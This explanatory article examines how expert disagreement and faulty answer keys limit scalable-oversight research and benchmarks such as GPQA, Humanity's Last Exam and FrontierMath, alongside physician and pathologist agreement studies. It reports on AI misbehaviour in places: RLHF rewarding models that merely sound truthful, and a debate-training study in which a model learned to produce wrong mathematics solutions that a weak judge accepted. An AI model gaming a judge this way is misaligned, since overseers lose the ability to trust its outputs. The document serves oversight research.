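# Expert disagreement as a limit on answer keys for hard questions

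## Why do weak-judge protocols need expert labels?

An answer key is the set of answers that count as correct when researchers score an AI system. Anyone can write one for school arithmetic, but for graduate chemistry, radiology or contract law, researchers have to ask specialists. Each answer a specialist gives to an item is an expert label. Specialists make mistakes, and on many hard questions they disagree with one another, so a key made of their labels will contain some undetected errors and some answers that other specialists would dispute.

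The difficulty is greatest in scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Developers commonly train language models by having people rate outputs and rewarding the model for high ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This works when the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot do this, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

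Suppose a scan shows a nine-millimetre nodule in a patient's lung, and she could have a biopsy now or a second scan in three months. An AI system recommends the biopsy, and someone with no medical training has to decide whether that is right. This person is a weak judge, meaning a person or model less capable at the task than the system being evaluated. A weak-judge protocol is a procedure designed to let such a judge reach correct verdicts.

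Hiring more untrained judges does not solve the problem. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that crowdsourced raters do well at simple image labelling but cannot reliably judge whether health advice is clinically appropriate. Using another AI model as the judge is also risky, because two models can give the same answer when a specialist would give a different one.

### Debate, consultancy and weak-to-strong training

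In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge about which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a zero-sum game. Both systems see the question and state an answer, they take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge then picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. In the lung case, one debater might argue for a biopsy because the patient smokes. The other replies that the nodule looks the same as it did two years ago, and the first answers that the older scan was too coarse to show growth. The judge only has to settle the narrow point where the exchange stops, rather than survey all of radiology. This depends on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter.

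Consultancy is the comparison protocol, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst-case version of RLHF, with the consultant defending the wrong answer half the time. A consultant defending the biopsy will answer questions about the patient's smoking, but nobody has a reason to mention the scan from two years ago. When human debaters and consultants argued about short stories that the judges had not read, the judges reached the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In a gentler version, open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that weak AI judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Training on their verdicts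 would therefore risk reinforcing the consultant's mistakes.

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from labels produced by a weaker model, without any argument. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used this setup as a stand-in for humans supervising a superhuman system. In the lung example, a small model would label thousands of scans "biopsy" or "wait", some of them wrongly, and a large model would train on those labels. The hope is that the large model already understands the task well from its earlier training, so the labels only need to show it which task to perform, and it does not copy the small model's errors.

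### Training signal and answer key

In weak-judge protocols, researchers can use expert labels as a training signal for the judge or the system it judges, and as an answer key for checking whether the protocol worked.

In their weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues made most of their weak supervisors by training small models on "ground truth" labels, which researchers take as correct. For the lung question, those labels would come from radiologists, and the small model would learn the radiologists' errors before it labelled anything. Developers also train the judged system directly on expert labels. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that developers rely heavily on expert labels and on ratings by other models in fields such as scientific experiment design, where no program can check the result.

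Debate can remove the need for an expert at this point by using the judge's verdict as the label, but the labels then contain the judge's errors instead of the expert's. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses debate as a learning problem and shows that a few wrong verdicts can produce a large error in what the model learns.

Testing whether a protocol worked requires an answer key, even if its training used no expert labels. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained a language model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The judge saw only the solution in the baseline, and also saw a critic's argument against it in the debate version. They kept the reference answers out of both kinds of training because, they reasoned, anyone who had such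 answers would train on them and not need a judge.

In the baseline, the reward rose while accuracy on the reference answers fell, because the model had learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. A researcher who saw only the judge's verdicts would have seen steady improvement. Under debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the reference answers, and it stayed near its peak as training continued. Researchers needed the reference answers to see these differences in accuracy, and would also have needed them to stop training the baseline when its accuracy was highest.

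Weak-to-strong research depends on the key still more heavily. Its standard measure is the performance gap recovered:

(score of the strong model trained on weak labels − score of the weak supervisor) ÷ (score of the strong model trained on ground truth − score of the weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 70%, and the same model trained on ground truth scores 80%, the measure is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, and nearly 80% when they added a training term that encouraged the strong model to make confident predictions. *Trust Functions* (2026) still describes the remaining gap as persistent. All three scores are measured against ground-truth labels, and two of the three models were also trained on them. Burns and colleagues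 concede in a footnote that no such labels will exist for superhuman tasks that people cannot evaluate.

Experts have a more visible role in an older design called sandwiching, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) turned into a research programme. The researchers pick a task on which a model does worse than experts when used in straightforward ways. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts provide the standard of comparison. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues simplified this across nine tasks by replacing the group of experts with the fixed labels of existing datasets, which is much cheaper. The specialist datasets still depend on experts, though, because somebody with the relevant training had to write or check the labels.

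For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of non-expert human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Accuracy here is the share of judgements that matched the researchers' own answer key.

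Michael and colleagues could trust their answer key more than most because of how they chose the questions. They took reading-comprehension questions that most people got wrong with 45 seconds' access to the story and that every annotator with unlimited time got right. The experts in that experiment were people who had read the story, and the selection removed any question on which they disagreed. This method is much harder to apply where expertise takes years. One of the nine tasks in the 2024 experiments was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and researchers have to measure separately how often specialists answer such questions correctly.

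### Three reasons why an expert may differ from the key

Suppose the key for the lung question reads "biopsy" and a radiologist answers "wait". She may have misread nine millimetres as six, in which case a second look would change her answer. The item may instead be at fault. For example, its writer may have left out the earlier scan, typed the wrong option into the key, or followed a guideline that has since changed, so the radiologist can be right and the key wrong. Or she and the item's writer may both have read the full record correctly but weigh the danger of the biopsy against the danger of a three-month delay differently, and competent people can disagree about that indefinitely.

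If specialists match a key on 80% of its items, the other 20% might reflect careless experts, broken questions, honest differences of opinion, or some mixture. The figure alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes, since a spreadsheet records them all as mismatches. Each cause needs a different remedy. More time and a second reading will catch many slips, while someone has to repair or delete a faulty item. Where experts really disagree, there may be nothing to correct, and a key that allows only one answer doesn't show that informed people would give another.

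### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

This last sort of disagreement is more common on some kinds of question than on others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) follows the AI researcher Jan Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy. People are good at spotting a bus in a photograph, though nobody can write down exact rules for doing it. The troublesome cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Whether the lung nodule is cancerous lies toward the crisp end once a laboratory has the tissue, but whether to do the biopsy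 at all is a fuzzier question.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and related protocols assume a large question can be broken into small ones that a single human can judge clearly and correctly. For hard research tasks, they expect experts to still disagree on some of the small questions. The lung debate could easily come down to whether finding a possible cancer three months sooner is worth a small risk of a collapsed lung. Anyone can understand that question, but a weak judge cannot settle it by deferring to the specialists if they are split. Breaking the problem down still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often that holds. To test protocols, they suggest, among other things, using tasks that a domain expert finds easy to evaluate and a non-expert finds hard, with the expert's evaluation as ground truth. How well that works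 will depend on whether a second expert would have given the same evaluation.

Researchers can avoid relying on expert labels by choosing tasks with clear-cut answers. Elasky and colleagues found that most available benchmarks were either saturated, meaning that the best models already scored near the top, or noisily labelled, so they used programming problems and abstract grid puzzles, where a program can mark every answer. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the weak judge's verdicts for three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure of how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, and made no difference for the other two. They the describe the idea that this result carries over to fields with less clear-cut answers as a hypothesis. So some of the cleanest evidence about weak judges comes from tasks that need no expert labels, which are also the tasks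 where a weak judge is least needed.

The definition of a crisp task requires both a single right answer and agreement among experts, but a task can have one without the other. A hard problem in quantum mechanics may have exactly one right answer, yet two physicists may answer it differently. Experts can also agree and be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon it.

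### Agreement rate and kappa

The simplest measure of how far experts agree is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two experts give the same label. Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 cases, each calls 20 of them diseased, and they agree on 80. Those totals allow only one arrangement:

| | Doctor B: diseased | Doctor B: healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: diseased | 10 | 10 |
| Doctor A: healthy | 10 | 70 |

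An agreement rate of 80% sounds respectable. But most of these cases look healthy to both doctors, and two people who said "healthy" 80% of the time at random would agree often too. They would both say "diseased" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of cases and both say "healthy" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so chance alone gives an agreement of 0.68. Kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

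kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 ÷ 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows that when one doctor calls a case diseased, the other agrees only half the time, which is why kappa is so much lower than 80% here. If each doctor had called 50 of the 100 cases diseased and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.6. The same agreement rate can therefore produce quite different kappas, so a comparison between fields needs to account for how common each label is.

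Neither measure shows who is right. If each case has a true answer, one of the two doctors is wrong on each of the 20 cases where they disagree, and both may be wrong on some of the 80 where they agree. Two doctors who learned the same mistaken rule could agree on every case and reach a kappa of 1, but a key made from their labels would repeat the mistake wherever the rule applied.

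## How often are experts right on graduate-level science questions?

The most direct measurement comes from GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), because its makers had specialists answer one another's questions. Experts wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not give the answer away. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, after spending an average of more than half an hour per question with unrestricted web access.

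David Rein, GPQA's lead author, explains in a post on an NYU website how the team checked the questions. Two experts in the writer's domain and three non-experts tried to answer each question. The writer could revise it after the first expert's attempt, but not after the second's. Rein's rough breakdown of the time is 30 minutes to write a question, 15 for each expert who checked it and 20 for each non-expert, though the non-experts ended up spending over 35 minutes because large bonuses rewarded correct answers. On that breakdown, the expert results come from specialists working fairly quickly.

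### Where the 65% and the 74% come from

The expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. Rein's team then read every validator's response, and found that in a quarter of the mismatches the validator had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Out of 100 answers, 35 were mismatches, and a quarter of 35 is 8.75. Adding those back gives the second figure:

65 + (0.25 × 35) = 73.75, or about 74%

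The 65% is an agreement rate between writers and validators. Rein uses the 74% as an estimate of the share of questions that have a single objectively correct answer, which the key gives. People easily confuse the two figures. *Sanity Checks*, for instance, describes the 74% as expert accuracy after discounting questions that the experts found flawed, but Rein discounted the experts' own mistakes.

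Together, the two figures give a rough range for the chance that an expert gets a sound question right, though neither is that chance itself. If every question was sound, the experts were right 65% of the time. If only 74% were sound, and the experts never matched the key on the others, they were right on 65 ÷ 74, or 88%, of the sound ones.

The 74% could be too low or too high. Some validators must have made mistakes without describing them, which would mean more of the questions are sound. But a validator who concedes after learning the writer's answer may just be deferring to the writer.

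### The Diamond subset

Most published GPQA scores use Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both expert validators chose the answer in the key, or if one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong.

Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound. Taken at face value, this rule would imply 100%, but a validator can agree with the writer by luck or for a wrong reason. He guesses that this seldom happens, but calls that an intuition, not based on any measurement. The only check he can think of is to have the writer and the validators discuss each question together.

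The filter removes more unsound questions if experts' errors are independent, meaning that one expert's mistake doesn't make another expert more likely to make it too. Suppose 26 of every 100 collected questions are unsound. If validators match the key on an unsound question only by luck, one time in four, both will match on one in sixteen, and 1.6 unsound questions will pass. For validators to match the key on 65% of all questions, each must match on 79% of the 74 sound ones, so both match on about 46. Only 3% of the filtered set is then unsound. Now suppose experts tend to make the same mistakes as the question writers, so that each validator chooses the writer's wrong answer half the time. Then 6.5 unsound questions pass alongside about 37 sound ones, and 15% of the filtered set is unsound.

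The non-expert condition makes the filter slightly worse at removing questions with wrong answer keys. If a non-expert finds the true answer to such a question online, it counts as a failure, which helps the question qualify.

Rein also discusses a faulty question that still had a usable answer. It asked for the Kraus operators of a quantum state. Kraus operators are matrices that describe what a noisy process does to a state, so only processes have them. The first validator admitted a careless mistake, said they liked the question a lot, and noted that a solver could find the answer by eliminating options that broke two mathematical conditions. The second validator spotted the wording error, but too late for a revision. Rein also lists a wrong coefficient. Despite both errors, a physicist who wrote to him after the release could tell that the intended option was correct.

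A mistake in a question is a different fault from a wrong answer key, and a wrong key distorts a score more. The first validator's comment is the kind of admission that raised the figure from 65% to 74%. If the team counted it that way, the 74% includes at least one question with errors.

### Reading a score of 96%

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, now puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Vals AI, another testing firm, listed three models from different developers at between 94.7% and 95.5% on its *GPQA Diamond* page on 1 September 2026. It no longer tests new models on Diamond because scores have saturated.

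Rein suggested treating expert agreement as a ceiling, the highest score that still measures what the test is meant to measure. He assumes that models learn to answer the good questions first, and argues that gains above the ceiling increasingly come from predicting question writers' mistakes. Models can do this because many mistakes are predictable, such as common misconceptions or obvious typing errors.

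A score of 96.3% on 198 questions is about 191 matches and 7 misses. If 26% of Diamond (about 51 questions) were unsound, the model would have had to pick the writer's answer on at least 44 of those. This is hard to believe unless most of them were like the Kraus question, with an answer that a competent reader could still work out. The score is therefore decent evidence against the bottom of Rein's range, but not proof. The questions have been public for years, so a model may have seen the answers in training. It may also have learned the same misconceptions as the writers from the same literature.

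We can learn even less from the score about the seven misses. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from exam design to rank 19,164 questions, 165 of them from Diamond, by how suspicious the pattern of models' answers looks. Six of the 165 are among the 874 most suspicious, where a random draw would have put seven or eight. On these six, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on the same wrong option. A faulty key would produce this pattern, but so would a well-made trap, and the paper treats GPQA's keys as correct because non-experts cannot settle the matter.

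A short Daily News item, *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, describes a 2026 audit that blamed faulty questions for top models getting stuck at 92–93% on GPQA Diamond. With the broken questions removed, accuracy rose to around 98%. The 12% in the title is an upper figure for GPQA and two other benchmarks together, so it can't be taken as Diamond's error rate. If faulty keys had really limited scores to 93%, the models that reached 96% on the standard set would have had to learn to reproduce some of the faults.

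### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) first screened its questions against AI models, whereas GPQA tested whether other experts could answer its questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised HLE and described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026). HLE has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, who had to test each question on leading models before submitting it. All the models had to get a short-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. The best 50 questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each.

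Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions that had passed. The material was so specialised that the organisers did not expect them to verify each solution in full, and asked them mainly to check that each question followed the guidelines. After the release, the organisers offered bounties for error reports.

*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes a 2025 check of the exam's answers by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse used one of its agents and independent experts to compare the official answers to 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research. The research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, and supported about 50%. The remaining answers, about 20%, were "nuanced", meaning that they depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly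 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

HLE's organisers ran checks of their own and got lower figures:

| Who checked | Which questions | What counted against the key | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published research directly contradicts the answer | 29% |
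| HLE organisers | A subset in biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer dissents | 25% |
| HLE organisers | The same subset | Disagreement remains after review by several experts | 18% |
| HLE organisers | A sample from the whole exam | Disagreement remains after auditors, authors and organisers confer | 15.4% |

The middle two rows cover the same questions and differ only in how many experts must disagree with a key for it to count as wrong. The organisers defend requiring more than one dissenter by citing cases in which one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Under the one-dissenter rule, an objection from a reviewer who had not read that paper would have been enough to reject a good question. Adding reviewers under that rule can only raise the figure, since any of them might object.

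They give two further reasons why outsiders might reject a sound answer. Some questions rely on the contributor's unpublished laboratory experience. Others ask for the most plausible of the listed options, and a reviewer who searches the literature for an answer to the open-ended version may find one that isn't listed.

If an answer rests on one person's unpublished observations, a literature search cannot fairly refute it, but nobody else can confirm it either. Conferring with the author also gives a say to someone already committed to the answer. The 18% may therefore exclude some errors that the 25% includes, though the 25% also includes some reviewers' mistakes. FutureHouse's 29% is close to the one-dissenter figure, and its margin of error extends down to 25.3%, so the two checks conflict much less than the headline figures of 29% and 18% suggest.

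The last row comes from a different kind of check, in which the organisers hired students from top American universities to solve 200 questions in full. The organisers then removed or revised questions with the faults they had found, and repeated the exercise on another 200. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The organisers call the result an "expert disagreement rate", though some of those who disagreed were students.

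### Repairing the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. In the first of two stages, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several AI models then made eight attempts at each question, and the team compared their answers with the key. Internal experts weighed all this and passed a question only if they saw no serious doubt about its wording or answer. They passed 668 questions unchanged.

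The second stage dealt with questions that looked faulty but fixable. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs and were told to keep what each question was meant to test. A final group of experts then adjudicated, meaning they chose between the repairs or combined them. This stage produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 as uncertain, because the experts could not agree or because checking the answer needed knowledge that the team did not have.

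The 73% figure for HLE includes questions whose answers are valid, so the share of false answers is lower. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which is not scored, and about half of the questions that failed the first stage still had a valid answer. The share of questions labelled uncertain also depends heavily on the field. Among questions that failed the first stage, the team judged 37% of the mathematics answers wrong outright, but could not decide on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of those in physics, engineering and the humanities. The second stage covered only mathematics and the sciences, so a doubtful history question had little chance of repair.

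Some of the corrections are indisputable, such as one to a physics solution that contained a negative value for an energy that must be positive. Others are closer to differences of opinion. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a small draft model propose text, which the larger target model accepts or rejects piece by piece. An HLE question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used as both draft and target. The original answer was "less than 1", because the hardware performs the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the formula because the two probabilities it compares are equal. An engineer who has seen rates slightly below 1 in practice could reasonably defend the original answer.

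After the repairs, scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average across the whole exam, and by 30 to 40 points on questions with a corrected statement or answer. GPT-5.2 went from 33.4% to 43.3% overall, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the corrected questions. No model in the main comparison overtook another, so the faulty keys had distorted the scores much more than the ranking. Part of the rise may come from the repair method itself, because the team used models' answers as evidence when deciding which keys to change.

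### FrontierMath

Unsettled science could explain HLE's trouble. Biologists argue about how to interpret experiments, and the best-supported answer can change from one year to the next. Mathematics is a useful comparison because its problems are among the most clear-cut.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 problems in the set.

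Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up the 42%, according to a breakdown on systems-analysis.ru. It changed or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier (38%), and 128 of the 300 in the easier tiers (43%), so the hardest problems were no more likely to be faulty. As with HLE, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

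A problem that takes an expert a day to solve takes a second expert about a day to check, and few projects can pay for that on every problem. The writer's mistakes then stay in the answer key because nobody has repeated the work, even when mathematicians would agree on the correct answer.

### Does choosing questions that models fail also choose faulty keys?

Ríos traces HLE's errors to how its organisers selected questions. If a question's key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so a filter that keeps only the questions models fail will let nearly every wrong key through.

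Keeping only the questions that defeat models can greatly raise the share with wrong answers, even when contributors are careful. HLE's organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to defeat the models, and about 13,000 questions succeeded. Suppose the contributor had the wrong answer in just 3% of the attempts, or 2,100. If nearly all of these defeated the models, they would make up 16% of the 13,000, because the filter would have removed most of the sound questions and almost none of the faulty ones. Contributors could also edit a question and try again, with prize money as an incentive, and an edit that accidentally made the question unanswerable would have defeated the models too.

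As models improve, they fail fewer sound questions, so flawed questions make up a larger share of their failures. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of HLE's 202 text-only physics questions, and it failed 98. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere attributed 86 of these failures to a faulty question or key and 4 to the automatic grader, leaving 8 real mistakes by the model. In one of the 86, about the apparent angles between four stars, the question's author reached the right algebraic expression but made an error in the final arithmetic, missing the correct answer of 2 − √2. With the 86 questions removed, the model's average score rose from 47% to 79%.

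Those 86 faulty questions are 43% of the 202. The same reviewers also checked three other physics sets, built mostly from existing exercises and exams. They examined the questions GPT-5.6 Sol failed in a sample of 100 from each set and found 13, 18 and 26 faulty ones. HLE's higher rate would be expected if its filter had concentrated the faults, but its questions are also harder to check, and GPT-5.6 Sol had only one attempt at each question in two of the other sets.

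Selection by model failure cannot be the whole explanation. Ansari and colleagues also checked two expert-written sets and reviewed every question they took on, whether or not the model had failed it. They found faults in 30 of 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory, and in 21 of 56 in CritPt, on research-level physics. Most of the faulty questions needed only a repair. One CritPt question asked for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the results differ by a factor of four. A specialist who always uses one convention might never notice the omission.

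The count of 86 faulty questions is also uncertain, because it depends on the reviewers' own judgement. Two physics PhD students independently judged what had gone wrong in 84 of the 98 HLE questions, and they agreed on 60, or 71%. In 13 of the 24 disagreements, one student blamed the question and the other blamed the model. Because the students blamed the question so often, they would have agreed on many cases by chance, and the published counts imply a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of no more than about 0.36. A third reviewer settled each disagreement. All the reviewers could see the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, which may have biased them in the model's favour. Still, they would have to be wrong very often to overturn the general finding.

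Failure by many models at once also does not prove that a key is wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of medical questions in which one AI model checked the keys and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answer, re-examined every objection. On 94 questions, all twelve models tested missed the published answer and at least eight agreed on a different one. The objection to the key held up on review in 59 of these cases, but not in the other 35. No clinician has yet ruled on either group.

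Models can also be consistently wrong for ordinary reasons. Ansari and colleagues describe a sound HLE question about vacuum diagrams, which physicists use to organise calculations in particle physics. The correct answer was the sum of three numbers called symmetry factors. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead. An auditor who took a model's repeated answer as evidence against the key would have wrongly rejected this question.

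## How far do doctors and lawyers agree with one another?

Most of the faulty science questions had a right answer that somebody had missed or mistyped. Doctors and lawyers also disagree about correctly worded cases, including in their ordinary work, where the result may be a diagnosis or a deportation. Researchers measure this disagreement by giving several specialists the same case, or by comparing specialists whose cases come from the same pool.

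### Breast biopsies

After a suspicious mammogram, a doctor may take a sample of breast tissue for a pathologist to examine under a microscope. In a well-known 2015 study in *JAMA*, Joann Elmore and colleagues compared pathologists' diagnoses of such samples with those of a reference panel of experts.

*Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* describes the design of a closely related study. Three experienced pathologists each read 240 biopsies independently, then met to agree on a consensus diagnosis for each one. Pathologists from eight American states who regularly read breast biopsies then each diagnosed 60 of the 240. The four diagnostic categories were benign tissue, atypia (cells that look abnormal but are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

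*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives the overall agreement in Elmore's study as 75.3%. The Harvard pathologist Andrew Beck noted in *Progress in Medicine* (2015) that agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia.

The overall figure therefore depends on how many biopsies of each kind the researchers choose. Suppose they had used 90 invasive cancers and 10 cases of atypia. At Elmore's rates, the pathologists would have matched the panel on about 91 of the 100. With 10 invasive cancers and 90 cases of atypia, they would have matched it on about 53. In the related study, the experts marked 128 regions of atypia on the slides and only 36 of invasive cancer, so borderline tissue had a large effect on the overall result.

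### Reading the same biopsy twice

A pathologist can also disagree with their own earlier diagnosis. Jackson and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, had pathologists reread breast biopsies they had diagnosed months earlier. The pathologists repeated their earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS, but for only 53% of atypia, according to results quoted in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, which tests a new way of imaging tissue. Borgohain and Mariathas give a margin of error of about six points either way for the atypia figure.

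So pathologists matched their own earlier readings of atypia about as often as Elmore's pathologists matched the panel. One explanation is that a pathologist has roughly an even chance of calling a borderline slide atypia on any given day. If that were true of everyone, two readings by one person would differ as often as readings by two people, and differences in training or opinion would explain none of the disagreement.

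The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. A panel reaches its diagnosis through discussion, whereas the earlier reading was one person's, so 48% and 53% measure somewhat different things. Some pathologists may also be consistently more likely than others to call a slide atypical. Either way, an answer key made from one pathologist's readings would lose nearly half its atypia labels if the same person made it again months later.

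### Physicians grading an AI system's answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well AI systems answer health questions. Physicians read a conversation and the system's response, then decide whether the response meets a particular criterion, such as one about referring emergencies properly. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these decisions, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one response with one criterion, and exactly two physicians judged 94% of the cases.

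The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.36. In its analysis, OpenAI reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians and found that its grading model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that a developer who dropped the unusual physicians would barely reduce this disagreement. When they removed the votes of seven physicians with outlying grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Medical specialty also made little difference. They compared 26 specialties in pairs and found no statistically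 significant differences.

Missing information made more difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only uncertainty in the medicine itself | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

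Surprisingly, real medical uncertainty had no visible effect on disagreement. Perhaps physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled can still agree that a good response should admit it. But they may fill in a missing detail differently. If nobody has said whether the patient is pregnant, one physician may grade the response as if she is and another as if she isn't. Better-written cases should therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation.

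Nobody knows how much of the unexplained disagreement comes from physicians' own inconsistency. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from judgements that would have changed the next day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Jackson's atypia result to suggest that inconsistency could account for 20–40% of the unexplained disagreement, but they call this only a possibility.

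Borgohain and Mariathas also compared clear and borderline responses. Where physicians had marked more than 94% of a response's criteria as met, they split on 1.9% of cases. Where they had marked fewer than half as met, they split on 38.5%. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since a response that nearly everyone passes leaves little room for a split. An analysis designed to reduce this problem found the same pattern, but weaker. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad responses. The two percentages support the claim about good responses better than the claim about bad ones, because the lower group mixes terrible responses with mediocre ones.

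### Exam questions, written answers and X-rays

Physicians find far fewer problems in questions written to have a single answer. MedQA is a widely used set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google's Med-Gemini team had physicians relabel the entire test set. The team repeatedly drew committees of three raters for each question, counted their votes, and estimated that 2.9% of the questions probably had a wrong answer in the key. It also found other questions that lacked information needed to answer them.

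That 2.9% counts only MedQA questions where the physicians' votes went against the key, while HealthBench's 22.5% counts every split between physicians. One doctor's mistake can cause a split on HealthBench, but a committee would usually outvote it. Exam writers also try to avoid questions on which competent doctors differ, but doctors can't avoid those questions when treating patients.

How well the same physicians agree can depend on what they are judging. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians graded five AI models' written answers to a core set of 200 items. On average, pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.21. Alpha is a measure similar to kappa that also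 works for larger groups and numerical scales, and 0 and 1 mean the same as they do for kappa.

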